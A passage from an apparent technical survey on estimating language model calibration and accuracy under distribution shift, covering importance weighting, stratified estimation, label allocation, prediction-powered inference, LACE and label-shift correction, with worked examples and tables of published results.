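$$w(x)=\frac{n_P}{n_Q}\cdot\frac{d(x)}{1-d(x)}.$$

With 1,000 benchmark questions and 4,000 logged questions, a probability of 0.8 that a question came from the log means odds of 4 to 1. Dividing by 4, because the log is four times larger, gives a weight of 1. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.25.

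When the classifier is nearly certain, a small change in its probability changes the weight greatly. With equal sample sizes, a probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99. The classifier therefore has to be well calibrated. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, apply temperature scaling to their classifier for this reason. Wang and colleagues show that if no weight exceeds $M$, the mean squared error of the weights is at most $(M+1)^4$ times that of the classifier's probabilities. For a maximum weight of 9, this worst-case factor is 10,000.

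The classifier can also overfit. If it memorises the benchmark questions, it will overestimate the probability that they came from the benchmark and give them weights that are too small. The evaluator can avoid this by splitting the questions into two sets, training the classifier on one and computing weights for the other, then swapping the sets.

Pampari and Ermon list three common adjustments to the estimated weights:

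- Normalisation divides the weights by their average, so that they average 1. This removes any error that multiplies every weight by the same factor, such as a wrong value of $n_P/n_Q$.
- Clipping replaces every weight above some limit with the limit.
- Flattening raises the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which brings them closer together.

Clipping and flattening stop a few questions from dominating the estimate, but they also pull it back towards the unweighted benchmark result.

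### Effective sample size

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 900 of type A and 100 of type B, and the target has equal shares of both. The weights are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B, so half of the estimate rests on 100 answers. The effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{900\times0.556^2+100\times5^2}\approx360.$$

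If the model is right 80% of the time on both types, the standard error of the weighted accuracy is 2.1 percentage points instead of 1.3, as if the benchmark had only 360 equally weighted questions.

The evaluator can predict $n_{\text{eff}}$ from the two mixes before grading anything, because it is approximately $n$ divided by $\sum_x q(x)^2/p(x)$. If only 1% of the benchmark questions were of type B, $n_{\text{eff}}$ for 1,000 questions would be about 40. Pampari and Ermon's bound on the variance of a weighted loss grows with a closely related measure of the distance between source and target.

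Clipping the weights makes the estimate more precise by raising the effective sample size, but the weighted mix of questions then no longer matches the target. In the example of 900 and 100 questions, a limit of 2 doubles the effective sample size to about 720 but reduces type B's share of the total weight from 50% to 29%.

A reliability curve also needs enough data at each confidence level. In a bin with 95 questions of type A and five of type B, the effective sample size is 39, and the five B answers carry about a third of the weight. Grading one of those five incorrectly would move the bin's accuracy by more than six percentage points.

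Gupta and colleagues show that if the weights are known and lie between $L$ and $U$, then with high probability the error in every bin is below a bound proportional to $(U/L)^2/\sqrt{n}$. If the ratio of the largest to the smallest weight doubles, the evaluator needs 16 times as many questions to keep the same bound. In practice, the loss of precision is often much smaller. The ratio in the example is 9, which multiplies the bound by 81, but the standard error of the overall accuracy rises by a factor of only 1.7.

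A high effective sample size can also mislead. Suppose the classifier easily identifies every benchmark question and gives each one a weight of about 0.001. After normalisation all the weights are about 1, so the effective sample size is nearly the full sample and the weighted estimate nearly equals the unweighted one. This happened to Afrin and Shihab, whose classifier typically separated source from target text perfectly while the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24.

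The average weight before normalisation is a better check. If the source covers the whole target, the true weights average 1 over the source. Otherwise, their average is the share of the target that the source covers. An average of 0.001 suggests the benchmark contains almost nothing like the questions in the log.

### Overlap against invariance

Choosing what to include in $x$ creates a conflict between the two assumptions behind importance weighting. Suppose $x$ is everything the model receives, including the question, the earlier conversation and the system prompt. If the model, its tools, the grader and the correct answers are fixed, the model is equally likely to answer a given input correctly whether it came from a benchmark or a user. The covariate shift assumption then holds almost by construction. The main exceptions are questions whose correct answer depends on something outside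 the text, such as the user's location, and the evaluator can add those facts to $x$.

But few users type a benchmark question word for word, so the exact weight is zero for most benchmark questions and undefined for most users' questions. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, note that weighting can't help in regions where the source has no data.

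The evaluator can restore overlap by describing questions more coarsely, such as by topic, length or a sentence embedding (a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings). The assumption must then hold for the description instead of the full text, which makes it much more doubtful.

| Basis of the weights | Overlap | What has to be the same in source and target |
|---|---|---|
| Complete input | Almost none | The model, tools, grader and correct answers |
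| Embedding and confidence | Partial | Accuracy on questions with similar meaning and equal confidence |
| Topic and confidence | Good if the benchmark covers every topic | Accuracy within each topic at each confidence |
| Confidence alone | Usually good | The reliability curve |

Suppose that at confidence 0.8 a model is right on 85% of a benchmark's medical questions but on only 65% of users' medical questions, which are vaguer. Weighting by topic changes how much the medical answers count, but the estimate still uses the benchmark's 85% accuracy for them. If 40% of the target answers at that confidence are medical, this makes the estimated curve eight points too high at 0.8, even if the topic shares are exact and the benchmark is very large.

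It helps to include the model's confidence in the description. This requires no grading, because the model can answer the logged questions and report its confidence. If the weights use topic alone, the evaluator has to assume that the model is equally confident and equally accurate on benchmark and user questions within a topic. With confidence included, the evaluator only has to assume that benchmark and user answers with the same topic and confidence are right equally often.

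The evaluator can check overlap using ungraded questions, for example by looking for topics that the benchmark lacks. Checking that accuracy stays the same requires some graded target answers.

### Why ungraded target questions can't settle the matter

Afrin and Shihab's result that every procedure can be off by at least 1/4 has a short proof. Suppose every target question is the same question $x$, and the model always answers it with the same confidence. The model is right with probability 1/4 in world 1 and 3/4 in world 2. The graded source answers and the ungraded target questions are identical in the two worlds, so any procedure that uses only these data gives the same corrected confidence $v$ in both.

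Its calibration error is $|v-1/4|$ in world 1 and $|v-3/4|$ in world 2. These distances add up to at least 1/2, so one of them is at least 1/4. The safest choice is $v=1/2$, which is wrong by 1/4 in both worlds. Collecting more ungraded questions doesn't help, since they look the same in both worlds.

The argument also applies to estimating calibration without changing the confidences. If the model's own confidence is 1/4, its calibration error is 0 in world 1 and 1/2 in world 2, so any single estimate is off by at least 1/4 in one of them.

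Importance weighting avoids this result by ruling out one of the worlds. If $x$ also occurs in the source, covariate shift implies that the model's accuracy on it is the same there, and the evaluator can measure that accuracy from graded answers. If $x$ doesn't occur in the source, both worlds remain possible even under covariate shift, so the evaluator also needs overlap.

Knowing the overall accuracy on the target wouldn't be enough either. In another of Afrin and Shihab's constructions, half of the answers have confidence 1/4 and half have confidence 3/4. In one target, the model's accuracy at each level equals its confidence. In the other, the two accuracies are swapped. Overall accuracy is 1/2 in both targets, but the calibration error is 0 in the first and 1/2 in the second.

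### The first experiments with weighted recalibration

In 2020, two groups, Park and colleagues and Pampari and Ermon, introduced weighted calibration for image classifiers. Both groups train a classifier to separate source images from target images, turn its probabilities into weights, and fit a recalibration map to graded source images by minimizing a weighted loss.

Park and colleagues also try to create overlap. They train a network to extract image features that make source and target hard to tell apart but still let it recognise the object, then compute the weights from those features. They test on handwritten digits (MNIST and USPS), photographed house numbers (SVHN), and pictures of office objects from Amazon's website, a webcam and a DSLR camera. The table gives the average ECE on the target over ten runs, in percent.

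| Source → target | No correction | Temperature scaling | Weighted temperature scaling | Weighted, with shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
| MNIST → USPS | 21.3 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 33.9 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 21.6 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 8.6 |
| DSLR → Amazon | 35.1 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 21.3 |

Weighting greatly reduced the error from USPS to MNIST but more than doubled it from MNIST to SVHN. Almost all MNIST digits had weights close to zero for the SVHN target, so the result depended on a few images whose weights changed from run to run, and its standard deviation across runs was 9 percentage points. From DSLR to Amazon, ordinary temperature scaling nearly doubled the error and weighting barely helped, with only 74 DSLR images available for fitting.

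Weighting with the shared features gave the best results in four of these five tests, but much of the improvement came from the features rather than the weights. From DSLR to Amazon, the features alone reduced the error to 21.4%. They also don't remove the conflict between overlap and invariance, since training the features to look alike doesn't ensure that images with the same features are equally easy to classify. Wang and colleagues found that methods for adapting classifiers to a new domain tended to raise accuracy on the target but worsen calibration.

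Pampari and Ermon first tested weighting with known weights. They took two classes of images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and mixed them 1:4 in the source and 4:1 in the target, so the correct weights were 4 and 0.25. Ordinary Platt scaling raised the ECE on the target from 0.134 to 0.163. Weighted Platt scaling lowered it to 0.040, close to the 0.037 they got by fitting the map to graded target images. In another test, where the source and target mixes were similar (2:5 and 3:4), weighting increased the error from 0.018 to 0.023.

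These tests change how often each outcome occurs, so they are also examples of label shift. The two kinds of shift can occur together here because the image practically determines the correct class. The experiment shows that the method works with correct weights, but the researchers needed to know each image's class to assign those weights.

Weights estimated with a classifier gave mixed results. Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, provided 12 pairs of source and target. Weighting improved Platt scaling in 11 pairs and made no difference in the other, although in four of the 12 the original confidences were still better calibrated than the weighted result. Weighting improved temperature scaling in six pairs and worsened it in six. When Pampari and Ermon added enough noise to known weights, calibration became worse than with no correction. They conclude that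 the main need is better weight estimation.

### Estimating accuracy from a weighted map

Białek and colleagues use a weighted recalibration map only for estimation, which is closer to what an evaluator of a language model usually needs. Their method, PAPE, fits the map to weighted source data, applies it to the model's confidences on ungraded target cases, and averages the corrected confidences to estimate accuracy on the target. For a language model, subtracting this estimate from the average original confidence would give the mean gap between confidence and accuracy.

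They tested PAPE on 959 combinations of datasets and models built from US census records, estimating accuracy on successive batches of 2,000 cases. They measured the error in units of the standard error of a batch's accuracy, so chance variation alone would produce an error of about 0.8.

| Method | Average error for accuracy |
|---|---|
| Assume accuracy is unchanged | 1.62 |
| Unweighted recalibration map | 1.08 |
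| Importance-weighted accuracy | 1.04 |
| Weighted recalibration map (PAPE) | 0.97 |

Most of the improvement came from using the confidences on the target, even without weights. Weighting the map reduced the error a little more. PAPE was also better than directly averaging weighted verdicts, probably because corrected confidences vary less than verdicts of 0 or 1. Census records are much easier to weight than text because each has only a limited number of columns. Białek and colleagues warn that more features require more data.

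### A version for language models

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies importance weighting to multiple-choice questions. Conformal prediction gives a set of answers that should contain the correct one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. In the standard method, each graded source question gets a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. For a 90% frequency, the threshold is the 90th percentile of these scores, with a small adjustment for sample size. For a new question, the set contains every option whose own score is no higher than the threshold.

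If the target questions are harder, correct options tend to have higher scores, and the sets miss the correct answer too often. Lin and colleagues consider it infeasible to base weights on the full text of a prompt, so they convert each question into an embedding of 384 numbers. They then train a classifier to separate source from target embeddings and use the resulting weights to compute the percentile.

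Earlier weighted methods also add the new question's own weight to the calculation, at an infinite score. Under a large shift this weight can outweigh all the others, and the set then contains every option, which is safe but useless. Lin and colleagues replace it with the largest weight among the source questions. They prove that the infinite score's share of the total weight then lies between

$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{eff}}+1}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}+1}.$$

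For an effective sample size of 360, the share is between 0.3% and 5%. Below an effective sample size of 9, the share exceeds 10%, so a prediction set that aims for 90% coverage must contain every option.

They tested 16 open models on 17 subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, in a version with six options per question. They paired each subject as source with every other subject as target, for 272 pairs. The standard method's median coverage (the share of sets that contain the correct answer) was below 90% for several models. The weighted method had higher median coverage for every model, with somewhat larger sets. The largest gains were in pairs where the standard method had failed badly. Results were similar with three embedding models and three kinds of classifier.

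Some of the gain comes from the extra weight at infinity rather than from matching questions better. When Lin and colleagues reduced that weight, coverage could fall below the goal for subjects that differed greatly. Their guarantee also falls short of 90% by an amount that depends on how much the scores differ between source and target questions, and an evaluator can't measure that amount without graded target answers.

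Coverage also differs from calibration. It is an average over all questions, so prediction sets can contain the correct answer 90% of the time even when only 60% of the answers the model gives at confidence 0.8 are right. An evaluator could still use the same embeddings and classifier to compute weights for a reliability curve. Lin and colleagues didn't test this, and moving between MMLU subjects is probably easier than moving from MMLU to users' questions, which differ in wording and format as well as subject.

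## Measuring calibration within question groups and recombining

If an evaluator describes questions only by a label such as topic, importance weighting needs no classifier. The evaluator can divide the benchmark into question groups, measure confidence and correctness in each, and combine the results using each group's share of the target questions. Statisticians call this stratified estimation. It relies on the same assumption as weighting by topic, but it shows which groups the model is miscalibrated on, and the evaluator can reuse the group results when the target mix changes.

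### Recombining the results

Let $q_g$ be the share of group $g$ in the target, $\bar c_g$ the model's average confidence on that group and $a_g$ its accuracy. The mean gap on the target is

$$\sum_g q_g\,(\bar c_g-a_g),$$

and the groups' Brier scores combine in the same way. The reliability curve also depends on how often each group produces each confidence. If $f_g(c)$ is the share of the group's answers with confidence $c$, and $r_g(c)$ is the share of those answers that are correct, then

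$$r_Q(c)=\frac{\sum_g q_g\,f_g(c)\,r_g(c)}{\sum_g q_g\,f_g(c)}.$$

In this invented example, a model gives every answer a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.6.

| Group | Target share | Answers at 0.9 | Correct at 0.9 | Correct at 0.6 | Mean gap | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 50% | 80% | 95% | 70% | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Programming | 30% | 50% | 90% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
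| Medicine | 20% | 60% | 70% | 45% | +0.18 | 0.18 |

At confidence 0.9, the weights are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for general knowledge, 0.15 for programming and 0.12 for medicine. The estimated accuracy is (0.40 × 95% + 0.15 × 90% + 0.12 × 70%) / 0.67 = 89.4%. The same calculation at 0.6 gives 59.4%. Programming makes up 30% of the questions, but 22% of the answers at 0.9 and 45% of those at 0.6.

With access to logged questions, the evaluator can measure $f_g(c)$ in the target itself, so only $r_g(c)$ has to come from the benchmark.

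### Why the groups' ECE values don't average

In the example, the calibration error on the target is 0.006, because both points on the curve lie 0.006 below the diagonal. Weighting the three group errors by target share and adding them gives 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.066, eleven times as large. The results differ because pooling the answers lets opposite errors cancel, as with groups A and B earlier, and averaging the group errors doesn't.

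The average of the true group errors is therefore never smaller than the target's calibration error, but it can be much larger. It measures how far off the confidences are for people who know their question's group, such as a doctor who asks only medical questions. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) aims for calibration within groups of question-and-answer pairs, and recalibrates confidence taking the groups into account.

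Averaging the groups' ECEs is even less accurate when the groups are small because, as Brom and Weigang (2026) note in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, ECE is biased upwards when bins contain few answers. Suppose a model gives every answer in a group a confidence of 0.8 and is perfectly calibrated. With 25 graded answers, its ECE will still be about 0.06 on average, because the observed accuracy will rarely be exactly 80%. With 400 answers, this falls to about 0.016. Averaging the ECE of many small groups would thus show miscalibration even if there were none. The evaluator should combine the groups within each confidence bin before taking absolute values.

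### Choosing the groups

Grouping questions changes the estimated reliability curve only if accuracy at a given confidence differs between groups and the groups make up different shares of the benchmark and deployment questions. The evaluator must also be able to sort both sets of questions by the same rule.

Topic is usually the easiest way to group questions because usage studies publish topic shares. Difficulty may matter more, but how much depends on the model. Michael and colleagues measured how quickly overconfidence rises with difficulty in their questions about age at death. A slope of 0 means confidence fully tracks difficulty, while a slope of about 1 means it hardly responds. The slope was 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 but 1.00 for Claude Haiku 3, and averaged 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for the others. For a model like Haiku 3, an estimate that ignores a change in difficulty could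 be badly wrong.

Difficulty is hard to measure on users' questions, though. Michael and colleagues point out that questions people find hard can be easy for a model and vice versa, and that another model's difficulty ratings have their own biases. The evaluator also can't group questions by whether the tested model answers them correctly, because correctness is the outcome the evaluator is trying to estimate.

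Calibration can also vary by language. Brom and Weigang studied Jev, a model that chooses among options supplied by the caller. They set a confidence threshold on English examples so that at least 95% of the answers above it would be correct. The same threshold met this standard in only 8 of 51 other locales (combinations of language and region). *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that fitting a separate Platt scaling map for each language lowered ECE in African languages. The separate maps didn't increase the share of questions that models could answer in those languages at their English error rate, because Platt scaling normally leaves the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged.

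The form of a question is easy to overlook. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, tested seven open models with three prompt styles and found that the style changed which models scored best. They also found that option A was correct for all 500 questions in their original version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A model that favoured A would have looked very accurate, but users' questions rarely come with options. Manik and Wang measured accuracy, not calibration, but a change in accuracy without a matching change in confidence also changes calibration.

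Combining many labels can produce too many groups. Ten topics, three difficulty levels, five languages and two forms make 300 groups, so 1,000 graded answers would provide about three per group. The evaluator would also need the target share of every combination, such as difficult medical questions in Hindi, and published figures are rarely that detailed.

### When benchmark and user questions differ within a group

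Recombining, like weighting by topic, gives a wrong curve if users' questions in a group are harder than the benchmark's. If the model's accuracy at confidence $c$ is lower by $\delta_g(c)$ on users' questions in group $g$ than on the benchmark's, the estimated curve at $c$ is too high by the average of $\delta_g(c)$ over groups, weighted by $q_g f_g(c)$.

The evaluator can look for warning signs without grading any answers. If the model is much less confident on users' programming questions than on the benchmark's, the two sets probably differ in difficulty, and splitting the group may help. Equal confidence is weak evidence that the sets are similar, because a model may be just as confident on vague questions that it often gets wrong. The evaluator can check more directly by grading some target answers in the groups with the largest shares.

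### Overlapping groups and noisy labels

Simple groups require each question to have exactly one label, but a question can be both medical and badly worded. *MANDOLINE* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) allows overlapping groups, called slices. The user writes short rules, such as "contains the word *not*", and a program applies them to graded source examples and ungraded target examples.

With 20 slices there are more than a million possible combinations, most of which would be empty. Mandoline avoids counting them by assuming a simple form for the weights,

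$$w(x)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i\delta_i\,g_i(x)+\sum_{(i,j)}\delta_{ij}\,g_i(x)\,g_j(x)\Big),$$

where $g_i(x)$ is 1 if example $x$ belongs to slice $i$ and −1 otherwise. The second sum covers only pairs of slices that the user considers related. The fitting procedure chooses the coefficients $\delta$ so that each slice, and each related pair, is as common in the weighted source as in the target.

Rules make mistakes. For example, a rule that looks for the word "men" may miss comments about men that use other words. The user can therefore also state how often each rule is right, and Mandoline then averages over the possible true labels instead of treating the rule's output as correct. Chen and colleagues prove an error bound with three terms, which account for relevant changes that the slices miss, incorrect statements about the rules' reliability, and limited data. Only the last term shrinks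 as the sample grows.

They tested the method by estimating the accuracy of image and text classifiers. The table compares its average absolute error, in percentage points, with the errors from using the source accuracy unchanged and from using weights from a classifier trained on the full input.

| Source → target | No adjustment | Classifier weights | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, from 1% to 30% blurry (ResNet-50) | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
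| Online comments, different groups of people mentioned | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| SNLI → MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

For the comments, replacing human labels with keyword rules left the error at about 0.1 points. From SNLI to MNLI, Mandoline's largest error across eight models was 5.9 points, while every alternative tested had a largest error of at least 14.6 points.

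The choice of slices greatly affected the error in a harder test, where the target was HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to mislead models that rely on shared words. The error was 16.9 points with one slice for shared words, and 5.9 after adding slices for contradiction, sentence structure and model uncertainty. A further slice based on the classifier weights reduced it to 0.6, but only because the researchers had moved 1% of HANS into the source and the classifier could identify those examples perfectly. The estimate then depended mainly on that small graded sample from the target.

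The SNLI slices were based only on the model's predicted class and the entropy of its output, a measure of uncertainty closely related to confidence. Such slices can help estimate accuracy but are much less useful for calibration, because weighting by confidence alone leaves the reliability curve unchanged. To estimate calibration on users' questions, an evaluator would also need slices that describe the questions themselves. Chen and colleagues didn't test calibration, but the same weights could be used to estimate a reliability curve.

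### Empty and small groups

Some groups in the target may have no benchmark questions. An evaluator who drops such a group and rescales the other shares is assuming that its calibration matches their average. Merging it with a similar group is often more reasonable, but the evaluator should disclose the merge. Otherwise, the evaluator can collect new questions, exclude the group from the claim or report bounds, as for users who opt out of data sharing. If the missing group has a 5% share, the bounds on the target's mean gap are five percentage points apart.

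When a group has only a few questions, its result can be improved by borrowing information from other groups. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, combine the group's measured result $Z_g$ with a prediction $\hat f_g$ from a regression fitted to other groups:

$$\hat\mu_g=\frac{\hat\sigma_g^2}{\hat\sigma_g^2+\hat A}\,\hat f_g+\frac{\hat A}{\hat\sigma_g^2+\hat A}\,Z_g.$$

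Here $\hat\sigma_g^2$ is the estimated sampling variance of $Z_g$, and $\hat A$ is the estimated average squared difference between the groups' true values and the regression's predictions, obtained by subtracting the sampling variances from the observed squared differences. The method is a form of shrinkage, since it pulls noisy results towards the prediction.

Suppose the model answers 5 of 10 questions correctly, the regression predicts 75%, and predictions are typically off by 10 points, so $\hat A=0.01$. The sampling variance is 0.25/10 = 0.025, so the prediction gets a weight of 71% and the estimate is 68%. With 100 correct answers out of 200, the prediction's weight falls to 11% and the estimate is 53%.

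Across four small open models and a range of multiple-choice datasets, shrinkage reduced the mean squared error by an average of 30% compared with using each group's own result. The 95% confidence intervals were about 20% narrower and in most cases contained the true value at least 90% of the time. The method works for accuracy or Brier scores, and an evaluator could also apply it to the groups' mean gaps.

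Shrinkage is less clearly useful for the recombined total. It is designed to reduce the average error across groups, weighting each group equally, whereas the total weights groups by their target shares. Random errors in separate groups tend to cancel in the total, but if the regression makes many groups look better calibrated than they are, those errors add up. Shrinkage probably helps most when a group is small in the benchmark but large in the target.

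### Dividing 1,000 labels among three groups

If the evaluator grades $n_g$ randomly chosen answers in each group, the variance of the estimated mean gap is

$$\sum_g\frac{q_g^2\,\sigma_g^2}{n_g},$$

where $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance of confidence minus correctness within the group. In the earlier example, the standard deviations $\sigma_g$ are 0.28 for general knowledge, 0.41 for programming and 0.47 for medicine.

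Proportional allocation divides the labels according to the target shares. Optimal allocation, also known as Neyman allocation, makes $n_g$ proportional to $q_g\sigma_g$, so that more labels go to groups with more variable results. For 1,000 labels, the options compare as follows:

| Allocation | General knowledge | Programming | Medicine | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
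| A benchmark's existing mix | 700 | 250 | 50 | 1.64 |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 334 | 1.15 |
| Proportional to the target | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1.16 |
| Optimal | 395 | 340 | 265 | 1.13 |

Most of the improvement comes from giving medicine more than 50 labels. The other three allocations are about equally good because the standard deviations are similar. If the model were almost always right about general knowledge, with a standard deviation of 0.1, optimal allocation would assign only 187 labels to that group, and the standard error would be 0.84, compared with 1.00 under proportional allocation.

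An evaluator has good reason to prefer equal allocation if they also want reliable results for each group or expect the target mix to change. In the example, equal allocation gives nearly the lowest standard error for the total and halves the number of labels needed from any one group compared with a benchmark dominated by general knowledge.

Optimal allocation requires knowing the standard deviations before any grading. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, give the standard result that optimal allocation is at least as precise as proportional allocation if these values are correct. In their experiments with image classifiers, estimating the standard deviations from a model's uncalibrated confidence sometimes gave worse results than ignoring the groups.

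Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) explain how this happens in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They studied 19 systems on AttributedQA, where an answer counts as correct only if the cited evidence supports it. They grouped each system's answers by an automatic score and used the scores to predict which groups would vary most and so needed more labels. Compared with proportional allocation, this reduced the mean squared error for 13 systems, but the effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. For the system with the largest increase, the scores in the top group were close to 1, so the formula cut that group's labels from 25 to 5, although people accepted only 77% of its answers.

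Using the tested model's own confidence to allocate labels carries the same risk, because it assigns the fewest labels where the model may be most overconfident. The evaluator could instead estimate the standard deviations from a small pilot, but counting the pilot answers towards the final result can make the intervals unreliable. When Liu and colleagues did this on AttributedQA, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system. They recommend starting with proportional allocation.

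### Stratified prediction-powered inference

Human grading is expensive, but a model acting as a judge can score every answer. Prediction-powered inference averages the judge's scores over many answers, then corrects the average using a smaller sample that people have also graded. If the judge's scores average 0.85 over all answers, but average 0.05 above the human grades on the smaller sample, the estimated accuracy is 80%.

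Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, apply this correction separately in each group. The estimated accuracy is

$$\sum_g q_g\left[\lambda_g\,\bar S_g^{\text{all}}+\overline{(Y-\lambda_g S)}_g^{\text{graded}}\right],$$

where $S$ is the judge's score, $Y$ is the human verdict and the bars are averages. The coefficient $\lambda_g$ sets how much to rely on the judge in that group. At zero, the formula uses only the human grades. Separate coefficients help when, for example, the judge can check the capital of France but not the best way to cook a hamburger.

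They prove that stratification never increases the variance when samples are large and allocated in proportion to the group shares. Their tests sorted answers into ten groups by the judge's score. On Seahorse, a dataset of graded summaries, 300 human grades with the judge gave about as narrow a confidence interval as 600 without it.

Liu and colleagues suggest that grouping accounts for much of these gains. On their three datasets of human preferences, correcting with the judge's scores reduced the mean squared error by 5% to 38% without score groups. With ten groups, even the best possible linear correction reduced it by less than 4%, and fitting a separate coefficient for each group from the available labels increased it by 3% to 9%. With only 100 labels on one dataset, five score groups for each of its four task types worked better than ten, which left 30 of the 40 groups with just two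 labels.

These methods estimate averages over a single population. To use one for a deployment, the evaluator can set $q_g$ to the target shares. Within each group, however, the human grades and the judge's scores should come from the same kind of question. If people grade benchmark answers while the judge scores users' answers, the result is valid only if the judge makes the same average error on both.

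### LACE and the deployment-weighted score

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LACE, which uses several auxiliary signals for each answer: an average judge score, three comparisons with answers from other models, the tested model's stated confidence, and a measure of how much the judge's scores vary with its prompt.

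The central idea is to centre the signals within each group. Let $T$ be all the benchmark questions in group $g$ and $L$ a random subset that has been graded. LACE estimates the group's accuracy as

$$\hat a_g=\bar Y_L-\hat\beta_g^{\top}\left(\bar S_L-\bar S_T\right),$$

where $S$ is now the list of signals. Suppose 70% of the graded answers are correct, and their average judge score is 0.80 compared with 0.74 for the whole group. The graded sample was probably a little easy. With a coefficient of 0.5 on the judge's score, the estimate becomes 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.06 = 67%.

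Since $L$ is a random subset of $T$, the difference in parentheses averages zero over repeated samples. Any coefficient fixed in advance therefore leaves the estimate unbiased and affects only its variance, even if the judge is systematically generous. LACE fits the coefficient to the graded answers with ridge regression, which keeps coefficients small when data are limited. This protection against bias depends on drawing both averages from the same set of questions. If an evaluator replaced $\bar S_T$ with the average for users' questions, the difference would no longer average zero, and a poor coefficient could bias the result.

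If the signals explain a share $R^2$ of the variance in correctness within a group, and people grade a share $\pi$ of its questions, the best possible reduction in variance is by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-\pi)R^2}.$$

This factor can't exceed $1/\pi$, because the questions in the benchmark are themselves only a sample.

Zhang and colleagues tested LACE on three models and eight benchmarks, with 500 questions from each benchmark and 50, 100 or 200 graded answers. On average, using the graded answers alone gave a mean squared error 5.53 times that of LACE and 2.65 times that of the best alternative. LACE was the most accurate method in all 72 combinations of model, benchmark and number of graded answers, with gains ranging from 2.73 to 11.03 times.

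These gains measure how well LACE recovers the results for the 500 questions in the pool, and they would be smaller for the wider population of similar questions. With 200 graded answers, the measured gain was 5.43, although $1/\pi$ is only 2.5. If the formula for groups applied exactly, this would correspond to a gain of about 2 for the wider population. With 50 graded answers, it would be about 3.7.

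The groupings in the experiments were also simpler than a deployment usually needs. The experiments grouped questions by text length on five of the eight benchmarks, and by difficulty level, school grade or number of solution steps on the others. In most cases LACE estimated accuracy as a smooth function of one of these scales, so the results don't directly show how well it would work for groups such as medicine and law.

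For a deployment, Zhang and colleagues give each question the weight $\rho_i=q_g/p_g$, where $p_g$ is its group's share of the benchmark, and replace all the averages with weighted ones:

$$\hat a_Q=\bar Y_L^{\,Q}-\hat\beta_Q^{\top}\left(\bar S_L^{\,Q}-\bar S_T^{\,Q}\right),\qquad \bar Y_L^{\,Q}=\frac{\sum_{i\in L}\rho_iY_i}{\sum_{i\in L}\rho_i}.$$

The signal averages have the same form. The calculation of $\hat\beta_Q$ uses squared weights, because doubling a question's weight quadruples its contribution to the variance of the average. Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimate is accurate in large samples if the weights are known and bounded and the shift is a covariate shift. Their experiments cover only the accuracy profiles and don't test this deployment-weighted score.

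LACE estimates accuracy, but an evaluator could also get the mean gap between confidence and accuracy by subtracting that estimate from the model's average confidence under the same weights. For a reliability curve, the evaluator could treat each combination of topic and confidence bin as a group, but each group would then have far fewer graded answers.

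## Correcting for a change in how often each outcome occurs

Importance weighting and question groups both assume that the model is right equally often on the same kind of question in the source and the target. This assumption fails when outcomes become more or less common. In the earlier flu example, the same notes are more likely to mean flu during an outbreak. Label-shift correction handles this by weighting outcomes instead of questions. Podkopaev and Ramdas, in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, expect it to be easier than correcting for covariate shift, because a few outcomes need far fewer weights than a large space of inputs. The evaluator must assume that inputs with the same outcome are distributed the same way in the source and the target, and that every outcome in the target also occurs in the source.

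### The odds formula

Let $Y$ be an outcome, either 1 or 0, and $c$ the model's score for outcome 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the outcome at that score in the source are

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid c)}{P(Y=0\mid c)}=\frac{P(c\mid Y=1)}{P(c\mid Y=0)}\times\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}.$$

The same equation holds in the target, with $Q$ in place of $P$. Under label shift, the first factor on the right is equal in both, because a fixed model gives the same scores to the same inputs. Dividing one equation by the other leaves

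$$\frac{Q(Y=1\mid c)}{Q(Y=0\mid c)}=\frac{P(Y=1\mid c)}{P(Y=0\mid c)}\times\frac{w_1}{w_0},\qquad w_y=\frac{Q(Y=y)}{P(Y=y)}.$$

At every score, the odds change by the same factor, the ratio of the target's overall odds to the source's.

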